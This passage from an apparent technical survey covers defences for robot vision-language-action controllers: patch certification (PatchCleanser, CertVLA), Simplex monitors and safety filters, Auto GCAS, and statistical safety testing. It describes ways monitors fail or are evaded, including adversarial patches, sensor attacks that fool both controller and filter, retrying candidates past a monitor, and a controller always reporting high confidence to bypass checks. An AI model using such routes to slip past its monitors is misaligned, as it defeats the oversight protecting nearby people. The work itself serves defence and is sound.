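Along one axis, the patch begins at most s − 1 pixels after the start of the last mask that starts at or before it, so it ends inside that mask if s − 1 + P ≤ M, which is the same condition. The final mask sits against the edge of the image so that no strip is left uncovered. For a patch of side 32 in a 224×224 image, a grid of 36 masks of side 64, placed 33 pixels apart, is enough.

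At least one masked image is free of the patch, but the program must identify which one. It adds a second mask from the same set. If the first mask removed the patch, the second hides only ordinary parts of the image, and the classifier should keep giving the same answer. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will remove it, and the answer will change unless it was already right. Xiang and colleagues prove that the defence always returns the correct label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

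The best classifier in *PatchCleanser* (2022) was right on 83.9 per cent of clean images from ImageNet, a set with 1,000 categories. For 62.1 per cent of the images, the paper certified that no square patch covering 2 per cent of the image could cause an error. These figures come from labelled test images. A robot in use has no labels, so it can't tell whether this guarantee holds for the image in front of it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels.

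### How CertVLA accepts an action

Robot actions are continuous numbers, so a VLA will rarely give exactly the same action for two differently masked images. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces exact agreement with agreement within a tolerance. It assumes an attacker who knows the defence and can replace all the pixels in one connected region that fits inside a square of side P. The region can move between decisions.

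The defence covers part of the image with a mask i and runs the VLA on the masked image to get an action, Aᵢ. It then keeps mask i in place, adds each mask j in turn, and runs the VLA again to get Aᵢⱼ. If every Aᵢⱼ is close to Aᵢ, the robot executes Aᵢ. Otherwise, the defence repeats the process with the next choice of i.

Suppose the cart's defence uses three masks on the camera image, and its controller outputs a speed. A patch under mask 2 makes the network output 2 m/s when the correct speed is almost zero.

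| First mask | Speed with first mask only | With mask 1 added | With mask 2 added | With mask 3 added | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

With a tolerance of 0.3 m/s, only the second row passes, and the cart moves at 0.1 m/s. Whichever row passes, one of its second masks covers the patch, so the accepted action is within the tolerance of an action that the attacker could not influence. This holds even if the row's first mask did not remove the patch.

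Some pairs of masks disturb the VLA more than others, even without an attack. Lu and colleagues therefore measure how far each pair changes the action in clean runs and take the 95th percentile, Qᵢⱼ. Dividing a new disagreement by Qᵢⱼ gives a score zᵢⱼ that is comparable across pairs. (A tiny added constant prevents division by zero.) The score for a whole episode, meaning one attempt at a task, is

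S = max over q, min over i, max over j of zᵢⱼ at decision q.

The inner maximum gives the largest disagreement that any second mask causes for a given first mask. The minimum takes the first mask for which that disagreement is smallest, and the outer maximum takes the worst decision in the episode. S is at most a threshold τ exactly when every decision has a first mask whose action stays within τ under all second masks.

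Conformal calibration, a method for setting thresholds from examples, gives τ. The team computes S for n clean episodes that were not used to find Qᵢⱼ, sorts the scores, and sets τ to the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of clean episodes that the designer is willing to leave uncertified. With 99 episodes and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest score. If a new clean episode arises in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It is therefore at most τ with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of scores.

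If no first mask passes, the robot executes the action with the lowest score found so far instead of stopping, and the episode is no longer certified.

With K masks, the defence can need roughly K² runs of the VLA for a single decision. For an 8×8 grid of masks, one of the sizes in the study, the worst case is 4,161 runs. The defence stops as soon as a row passes and abandons a row at the first failure, but it needs at least 66 runs even if the first row passes. A robot that needs new actions every 0.4 seconds would have 6 milliseconds for each run in the best case and 0.1 milliseconds in the worst, unless it processes many masked images at once.

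### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lu and colleagues tested four VLAs in LIBERO against patches and adversarial object textures. The figures below are percentages averaged over LIBERO's four task groups. A task counts as "Certified" only if the robot completed it with every decision certified.

| Model | Patch: completed | Patch: certified | Texture: completed | Texture: certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
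| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

This is impressive as a practical defence. In the Tex3D experiments, adversarial textures made these models fail in about 70 to 90 per cent of runs when undefended, although the two studies' test conditions may differ.

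The real-arm result is much weaker. π0.5 attempted one pick-and-place task ten times in each condition. It succeeded 9 times without a patch, 4 times with one, and 6 times with the patch and CertVLA. Only 3 of those 6 successes were certified. With so few trials, the improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues' certified percentages also measure something different from PatchCleanser's. Xiang and colleagues check every pair of masks on a clean image, so their 62.1 per cent holds for every patch of the permitted size. Lu and colleagues count the certificates issued during runs under particular attacks. A different patch can't make a certified action stray beyond the tolerance, but it may cause more decisions to fail the test, so the 94 per cent is not a lower bound for all attacks.

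Clean calibration doesn't supply that bound either. It requires only one first mask to pass at each decision, so an attacker can put the patch where the masks that cover it would fail.

The main results use α = 0.5, which allows up to half of clean episodes to go uncertified. Lowering α would certify more of them, but it would also raise τ, giving the attacker more room to alter each action. The 94 per cent is puzzling at this setting because, with τ near the median of the calibration scores, only about half of similar episodes should pass, and an attack is unlikely to make passing easier. The test episodes probably differed from the calibration episodes in some way, but the conformal guarantee assumes that new clean episodes come from the same conditions.

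### Agreement is not safety

CertVLA certifies that each action is close to one the VLA would have chosen from the same position with the patch covered, but not that the action is safe. A network that ignored its camera and always swung the arm forward would pass every check, because masks would never change its output. Similarly, a VLA that picks up a knife left on a cup may do so under every mask.

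The claim about task success needs a further assumption, which Lu and colleagues call dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires that the robot complete its task in every run whose actions stay within the tolerance of attack-free predictions. Their tests of VLAs on randomly masked images make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it for every run. Even if the assumption holds, the robot could cause harm while completing the task.

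Small permitted errors can also add up. If an attacker can change the speed chosen at each decision by 0.1 m/s while staying within the test's limit, then after ten seconds the cart could be a metre from where it would otherwise have been. None of the certificates measures this drift, because each one compares the action with an attack-free prediction made from the cart's current position.

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) exposed OpenVLA-OFT to a patch in simulation, removed it, and let the model continue with clean images. After two seconds under attack, the model completed only 36.2 per cent of the long tasks that it completed without any attack. When random errors of the same size replaced the patch's effect, it completed 89.9 per cent, and when those errors always pushed in one direction, it completed 87.0 per cent. The patch had moved the robot into positions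 from which the model usually failed, even with clean images. If CertVLA executes a few uncertified actions and then certifies the next one, the robot may already be in such a position.

The size limit P is also a problem because it is measured in pixels. A printed patch that is 38 pixels wide from 60 cm away is about 76 pixels wide from 30 cm, and an arm with a wrist camera often moves that much closer to an object. A designer can allow for this with larger masks, but they hide more of the scene, and in the study fewer tasks were completed and fewer were certified as the masks grew. With an adversarial texture, the covering mask has to hide every visible part of the altered object, which may be the one the robot is supposed to grasp.

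Two separate patches fall outside the threat model unless one square of side P can cover both. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using pairs of masks instead of single masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs, and the second round combines those pairs with one another. CertVLA also gives the VLA the joint readings and the written instruction unmasked, so an attacker who falsifies either can change the attack-free prediction.

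## Runtime monitors, safety filters and fallback controllers

CertVLA compares a VLA's actions with one another, so it can certify an action that drives the arm into a glass. Runtime assurance instead places a much simpler program between the learned controller and the motors, and this program overrides any action that could take the robot out of the safe set. If the program works, nobody has to verify the learned controller, which can have billions of parameters. The US Air Force has used a system of this kind in F-16 fighters since 2014. However, the program also relies on sensors, so it can be vulnerable to physical attack too.

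### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. It has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the task well but comes with no proof;
- a fallback controller, usually simple and slow, which engineers have proved safe from every state in a known recovery region;
- a monitor, which predicts where the next action would take the robot and switches to the fallback if the robot would leave that region.

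The robot starts in the recovery region, and every action the monitor accepts keeps it there. When the monitor rejects an action, the robot is therefore still in the region, and the fallback can take over and keep it safe. For the cart, the fallback is full braking and the recovery region is d ≥ v²/2a. This safety argument doesn't depend on the untrusted controller, so developers could replace a VLA with a new version without redoing the argument.

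*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system built for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. Its monitor looks ahead by one or more control steps of 0.05 seconds. In 4,000 simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the untrusted controller steered the wrong way for three seconds, and looking one step ahead always kept the robot within the limit. On the real robot, with similar faults, looking one step ahead let it stray by 5 to 11 m, while looking 15 steps ahead kept it within 0.7 m.

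The monitor then supervised a neural network trained on recordings of human driving, with a look-ahead of 12 steps. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and the monitor intervened about once per run. Because the network drove well with little help, these runs are weaker evidence of protection than the runs with deliberate faults. The monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

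### A filter on the braking cart

A safety filter adjusts the proposed action instead of handing control to a different controller. It usually picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies a barrier condition. The cart's barrier function is h = d − v²/2a, the distance left over after stopping. If the controller proposes a deceleration b, then h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a), and the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes

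b ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

The filter computes the right-hand side and raises b to that value if the proposed b is lower. With α = 4 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, it starts to brake gently at 1.5 m. With a larger α, it starts later and brakes harder. In the limit of large α, the filter does not intervene until h reaches zero, and then it brakes fully. With perfect sensing, this happens at 1 m, the shortest distance in which the cart can still stop.

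Now suppose that the distance reading y can be wrong by up to 0.3 m. The true distance is at least y − 0.3, so the filter uses

h = y − 0.3 − v²/2a

and brakes fully at a reading of 1.3 m. The true distance at that moment is between 1 m and 1.6 m, so the cart stops somewhere between 0 and 0.6 m short of the obstacle. As long as the error stays within 0.3 m, it makes no difference how the controller chose b. A VLA that a printed patch has thoroughly confused could propose full acceleration at every step, and the cart would still stop in time.

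### The selection problem

The freedom to replace the learned controller depends on how the monitor checks actions. Many controllers generate several candidate actions and offer another if the monitor rejects the first. A monitor might judge each candidate separately, for example with a second neural network or a few simulated runs, and wrongly admit a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues consider a case in which every candidate is dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent. The chance that at least one of k candidates gets through is then

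1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

which is 40 per cent for 10 candidates and 92 per cent for 50. The controller doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen, because retrying is enough.

The risk is highest, and higher than with independent errors, if the monitor never makes two errors together. With an error rate of 5 per cent per candidate, the chance of a dangerous action is then 50 per cent after 10 candidates and 100 per cent after 20. If the errors always coincide, retrying does not change the risk. The robot's error rate can therefore differ from the monitor's error rate on single candidates.

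Wan and colleagues address this by computing a whole set of allowed actions without looking at the proposals. The set fails if it contains even one action that isn't viable. The cart's filter already works this way. With α = 4, a speed of 2 m/s and a reading of 1.5 m that may be off by 0.3 m, the allowed set is every deceleration from 1.2 to 2 m/s². The filter rejects any gentler deceleration a VLA proposes. However many actions the VLA proposes, the set can be wrong only if the reading is off by more than 0.3 m.

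### The separation theorem

The first part of Wan and colleagues' theorem concerns a single decision. Across all possible controllers, the highest probability of executing a nonviable action equals the probability that the allowed set contains one. No controller can exceed this probability, because the robot executes only proposals from the set. A controller that knew the true state could reach it by choosing a nonviable action whenever the set contained one. Certifying the whole set is therefore necessary and sufficient for a bound that holds for every controller.

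The second part covers a whole run:

Pr(violation) ≤ Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η

- Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the monitor's range of possible states at any time during the run.
- εₜ is the probability that the monitor makes a mistake in computing the allowed set at step t.
- η is the probability that the design-time proof doesn't hold, for example because the fallback fails to keep the robot safe.

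The εₜ terms add up quickly. At 20 decisions a second, a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake at each decision contributes 7.2 per cent over an hour. Wan and colleagues recommend computing the set without random sampling, which makes every εₜ zero and leaves Γ + η.

The bound also requires that nothing bypass the monitor. The robot must execute a proposed action only if it is in the allowed set, and must otherwise switch to the fallback. The controller must have no other route to the motors. A rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence is a less obvious bypass, because a faulty controller could get any action through by always reporting high confidence.

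This result is very useful against physical attacks because it holds even if the controller is actively trying to cause harm. A patch that takes over a VLA can do no worse than that, provided it doesn't also mislead the monitor. Sensor attacks enter the bound through Γ, and a value of Γ estimated from ordinary noise doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the errors. Even without an attacker, Γ is easy to underestimate. If a state has 13 components, and the range for each is independently right 95 per cent of the time, all 13 are right only 51 per cent of the time. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how small Γ and η can be on a real robot.

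### GUARDIAN

The cart's filter used a fixed error limit of 0.3 m. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead computes a new limit for every observation while the robot runs. It assumes an attacker can change each sensor value, such as the brightness of a pixel, by at most ε. A verifier computes linear bounds, like those in the two-neuron proof, on the perception network's output for every image within ε of the received one. The filter then adds the network's ordinary error, which engineers determine after training, to get a box X that contains the true state.

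The filter also has to know which actions are safe from every state in the box. To prepare for this, Rober and colleagues solve a game between the controller and the disturbances in advance, on a grid of states. Its solution V(x) is the smallest safety margin over the rest of the run when both sides play as well as they can, so the robot can stay safe from x exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. For a proposed action u, the filter computes

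Φ(u) = min over x in X and w in W of V(f(x, u, w))

and lets u through if Φ(u) ≥ 0. Otherwise it applies the action with the highest Φ.

The safety proof assumes that, near the edge of the safe set, correcting in the same direction helps in every state in the box. This holds for the cart, because braking helps at any distance, but fails for a drone that may have a ridge on its left or right. The proof also covers only systems that have one control input or split into parts with one input each.

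All three experiments were simulations. The first used the taxiing aircraft from the earlier proofs. An attack on its camera images drove the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but it stayed on the runway with the filter. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 runs consistent with the computed boxes, and all stayed on the runway. Each decision took 0.032 seconds, within the aircraft's control step of 0.1 seconds.

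In the second experiment, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. A filter that treated the attacked estimate as correct did not keep every run inside the permitted area. GUARDIAN did, and it took 0.0042 seconds per decision. The third experiment compared GUARDIAN with three barrier filters designed for measurement error, on a system with one state variable. Two of these filters were more conservative than GUARDIAN, and the other violated the safety limit.

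Unlike most filters, GUARDIAN deals directly with attacks on the perception network. But its threat model allows only small changes to each pixel, so it doesn't cover printed patches. The method is also currently impractical for a robot arm with many joints, because its grid grows so quickly with the number of state variables.

### Filters around VLAs and other learned policies

Filters for robot arms usually work from a simple geometric model of the hazard. AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA* (2025), keeps a VLA-controlled gripper out of an ellipsoid around an object the robot shouldn't touch. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to the wrist and forearm and to moving hazards. At the start of a run, a vision-language model names the hazard, a detector finds it in the camera images, and depth measurements give its shape and position.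 The filter then tracks the hazard and adjusts each VLA command to satisfy five barrier conditions, one for each guarded part of the arm.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes PACS, a filter that keeps the arm on its intended path and changes only its speed. Many times a second, PACS computes the space that the arm could occupy before it stops completely and the space that a nearby person could reach in the same time. If the two overlap and the arm could hit the person with too much energy, PACS brakes the arm. The researchers tested PACS with four controllers on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Three of the controllers were diffusion policies, which generate motions by gradually removing noise, and the fourth was a small VLA.

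The table gives percentages. In Agarwal's simulation, "unsafe" is the share of runs with a collision. For the real arm, it is the share of runs in which the arm touched the hazard, and for PACS, it is the share of time spent violating the safety rule.

| Experiment | Filter | Unsafe | Task completed | Completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal, simulation | Off | 65.6 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
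| | On | 27.3 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| Agarwal, real arm, 16 runs each | Off | 69 | 81 | not reported |
| | On | 19 | 69 | not reported |
| Römer and colleagues, real arm | Off | 56 | 79 | 0 |
| | On | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Agarwal's simulation counts a collision whenever the hazard moves more than a millimetre from where it should be. If only runs in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, the rate fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. With AEGIS, the collision rate was 35.7 per cent by the displacement measure, so the extra coverage and tracking helped.

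The improvement is large, but the filter still allows collisions in more than a quarter of runs, which is far from a guarantee. Poor perception explains only some of the remaining collisions. In one of the simulated conditions, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the collision rate only from 22.4 to 18.4 per cent. The barrier theory assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements and continuous control, so Agarwal treats the reduction as an empirical result. When no command satisfies all five conditions, the current version executes the VLA's original command. This bypasses the filter, so Wan and colleagues' bound doesn't apply.

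The zero violations for PACS show that the filter worked as designed on real hardware. A violation means that the arm could have hit the person too hard if the person had moved in the worst possible way, which is what the filter is meant to prevent. Whether it prevents injuries also depends on the limits for human speed and measurement error, and on the energy thresholds. For a hand, the threshold is 0.265 joules if the hand can move away but only 0.014 joules if the arm could clamp it.

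Neither experiment included an attacker. The obvious next step is to test a VLA with a safety filter against the patches, textures and badly placed knives from the attack experiments.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a good precedent because it protects against failures by the pilot, a controller that nobody can verify. A pilot who is disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from high acceleration may fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

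Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control at the last instant and pulls the aircraft up. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller and the pull-up is the fallback. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the people it saved, a trainee who had lost consciousness.

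Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures in December 2026, when Israel was buying the system for its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)). The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions (AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). The saves are strong evidence that a monitor can protect an aircraft from its pilot's mistakes, but they don't give a failure rate, because the count leaves out cases in which the system acted too late or not at all.

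The task is also easier than a household robot's because mountains don't move, surveyors have mapped them, and climbing nearly always helps. A robot arm in a kitchen has to find its hazards with a camera, and moving away from a glass may bring it closer to a person.

### When the filter uses the same sensors

A filter offers little protection against an attack that deceives both the controller and the filter. In several current designs, the two share a sensor. On Agarwal's real arm, one external camera supplied images to both the VLA and the filter. A flat patch would probably disturb the depth measurements less than the colour image, but the filter uses the colour image to find and track the hazard. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) presents a learned filter for wheeled robots that takes only colour camera images as input. It improved collision-free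 rates in a real-world study of 180 runs, but a patch could attack the filter's network just as it attacks the controller's.

The safety filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's own attention to locate what the robot should avoid. This saves computation, but in the patch experiments, successful patches drew the model's attention to themselves. A patch could therefore cause the filter to fail to locate the hazard at the same time as it misleads the VLA.

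Auto GCAS has the same kind of weakness because, as AFRL notes, it relies on GPS as well as its terrain map. False satellite signals could make it compare the flight path with the wrong terrain. Military receivers make such an attack harder, but the system's record covers accidents, so it is not evidence of how the system would perform under deliberate deception.

Two good replies are to give the filter a sensor that the attacker can't reach, such as a laser scanner for the cart, and to allow for the error explicitly, as GUARDIAN does. Both replace trust in the VLA with an assumption about the sensors, which is an improvement because engineers can test a laser scanner much more thoroughly than a VLA. But the ambiguity theorem still applies to the filter, so no algorithm can compensate when safe and dangerous states produce the same readings.

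### When the filter is too cautious

A filter that intervenes too often makes the robot useless, and people may switch it off. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the hazard but didn't finish its task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent with the filter. Most of those runs would otherwise have ended in a collision, and overall task success did not change significantly.

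How a filter intervenes affects task completion, as well as how often it does so. In Römer and colleagues' block-sorting task, the arm completed 43 per cent of its runs with a conventional barrier filter and 80 per cent with PACS. The barrier filter pushed the arm away from the person and into positions that were missing from the training data, and the policy often failed to recover. PACS avoids this by slowing the arm while keeping it on its path. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble the training data when the arm slows. However, because PACS can only slow the arm, it can't steer it around an obstacle such as a bottle.

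Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, requires that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary. The system can wait until the last instant because its terrain data and its model of the aircraft's performance are accurate. A filter that has to allow for larger errors must act earlier, so an attacker can stop the robot by making its sensor readings inconsistent.

### When nobody wrote the hazard down

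A monitor enforces only the conditions its designers specify. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or run out of fuel, usually without any danger of a crash. A Simplex monitor for driving safety detected none of the faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Adding the mission's rules to the monitor raised the completion rate to 73 per cent. The extended monitor still missed about 40 per cent of the faults, even though its designers knew which kinds to expect.

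For household robots, the list of possible hazards is much longer. One option is to have a large model identify them, as Agarwal's filter does to name the object to avoid. This usually worked, but in 6 of 624 simulated runs in one condition, the model gave a plausible wrong name and the filter guarded the wrong object. Relying on the model makes an unverified network part of the trusted monitor, so its mistakes have to count towards η or Γ. Keeping the arm away from an object also doesn't work when the task requires handling it, such as picking up a knife by its handle.

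Zheng and colleagues propose using large models to describe scenes and draft safety rules, with independent checks on their output and a Simplex layer underneath. This arrangement is sensible, but the checks can establish only that a rule is consistent and that the robot obeys it, so they can't reveal a hazard that neither the model nor the engineers identified.

### When there is no safe stop

Every method in this section needs a working fallback. Stopping is usually safe for the cart and an arm with brakes. A walking robot may have no safe way to stop, because cutting power to its legs mid-stride makes it fall, possibly onto a person or down a staircase.

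A standard simplified model treats the robot as a weight on a light leg, with the weight at a constant height z. If the weight moves forward at speed v, the robot can come to rest on its next step only by placing its foot a distance

v √(z/g)

ahead of the weight, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this is about 0.3 m. If there is a hole or a child's foot at that spot, the robot has to take more steps before it can stop, and the fallback needs to know where those steps can land. It therefore depends on perception again, which the cart's brakes do not.

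A fallback only has to keep the robot in states from which it can stay safe, so it doesn't have to stop the robot. Auto GCAS leaves the aircraft flying, and a walking robot could step in place or lower itself into a crouch. Engineers would have to prove that this manoeuvre works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it, on the actual floor and while someone may be pushing the robot. Even for Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot, which has a much simpler body, the proof for the fallback left out enough of the real dynamics that the monitor had to look ahead 15 times as far as the theory required.

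## Statistical evidence from trials and simulation

A trial tests the complete robot, including any physical behavior that a proof about a model leaves out, so trials can bound the failure rate of a VLA that is far too large to verify. But showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The bound also holds only if later runs resemble the trials, and an attacker can deliberately create conditions that differ from them.

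### Trials without a failure

Suppose a robot fails with the same probability p in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate is below, with 95 per cent confidence |
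| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9 per cent |
| 50 | 5.8 per cent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The check that compares an arm's joint readings with its camera image flagged the patch attack in all 20 trials on a real arm. With so few trials, its miss rate for such attacks could still be as high as 13.9 per cent (one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound).

"95 per cent confidence" here means that a robot worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that this is very different from a 95 per cent probability that the robot is better than the bound. The latter also depends on what people had good reason to believe before the test.

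### Trials with some failures

If k of the n runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact bound. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. With k = 0 and δ = 0.05, this is the formula for failure-free trials. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this method in *CORE-RL* to evaluate controllers whose internal workings they can't inspect. They reject the more familiar formula based on the normal distribution because it is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1. For example, after 20 trials without a failure, that formula gives a failure rate of zero with no margin of error.

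A two-sided interval applies the same calculation at each end, with δ = 0.025. CertVLA's tests on a real arm, with ten trials in each condition, give these 95 per cent intervals.

| Condition | Successes in 10 trials | Interval for the success rate, in per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 9 | 55.5 to 99.7 |
| Patch, no defence | 4 | 12.2 to 73.8 |
| Patch and CertVLA | 6 | 26.2 to 87.8 |

The last two intervals mostly overlap. If the defence had no effect and 10 of the 20 attacked trials were going to succeed anyway, CertVLA would get at least 6 of those successes by chance about a third of the time. Reliably distinguishing success rates of 40 and 60 per cent would take roughly 100 trials per condition. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluations of robot arms are often limited to 10–60 trials, and that papers often don't report whether their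 comparisons are statistically valid.

### The case against relying on tests

Regulators of civil aircraft commonly ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

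Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that meets this target fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

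They also ruled out two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one real program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to test faster than real time. Even if a system normally receives only one input a minute and is tested at 1,000 times that speed, finding the last bug that must be removed would take 42 years.

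Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from the other direction. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so after 1,000 good hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion good hours, and has no other evidence, has to watch a billion good hours first.

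The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

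### What has changed since

One reply is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, points out that driverless cars would still have seat belts and airbags, so a car that crashes no more often than human drivers do should also kill no more often. Showing that its crash rate is no higher takes only about a million miles. The argument is reasonable for cars, but it assumes that a machine's crashes are no more severe than a person's. Robot arms don't have decades of injury records that relate minor contacts to serious harm.

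Another reply is to use what engineers already know. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor state a confidence θ, before any road tests, that the failure rate is at most a target ε. The evidence might be a simple emergency-stop system that engineers have verified. Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required bound b is at least

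θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

If b is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it, a prior belief of θ = 0.9 means that reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ = 0.5 it takes 273 million, so a weak prior belief barely reduces the mileage needed.

A single death caused by the car would also raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, in the paper's example where the best any car could achieve is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. Under the least favourable belief, a safe car is almost perfect and would hardly ever kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain unachievable.

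Computers have also become much cheaper. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that scores each run detects every failure. They also say they did not set a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

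More data does not help much if the records are poor. A safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to be cautious. Classifying the failures is also hard, because when a monitor brakes and no accident follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

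### Importance sampling

Plain random simulation wastes nearly all of its runs when failures are rare. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, estimates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10 per cent takes about 10 million runs, of which only about 100 fail.

Importance sampling draws the test cases from a different distribution, Q, in which failures are common. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

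p̂ = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is how likely case xᵢ is in real use, and Q(xᵢ) is how likely it is in the tests.

The cart that brakes at a reading of 1.5 m hits the obstacle if the reading is more than 0.5 m too high. If the error is constant during each run and normally distributed between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a collision happens about once in 3.5 million runs. Plain simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate that rate to within 10 per cent. If the simulator instead draws errors centred on 0.5 m, half of the runs end in a collision, and each collision gets a tiny weight to correct for the oversampling. About 570 runs then give the same precision.

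The leading application is to self-driving cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and behave normally otherwise. They tested a real car on a track among this simulated traffic, then weighted the crashes to estimate the crash rate in normal driving. The method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less testing than ordinary driving would.

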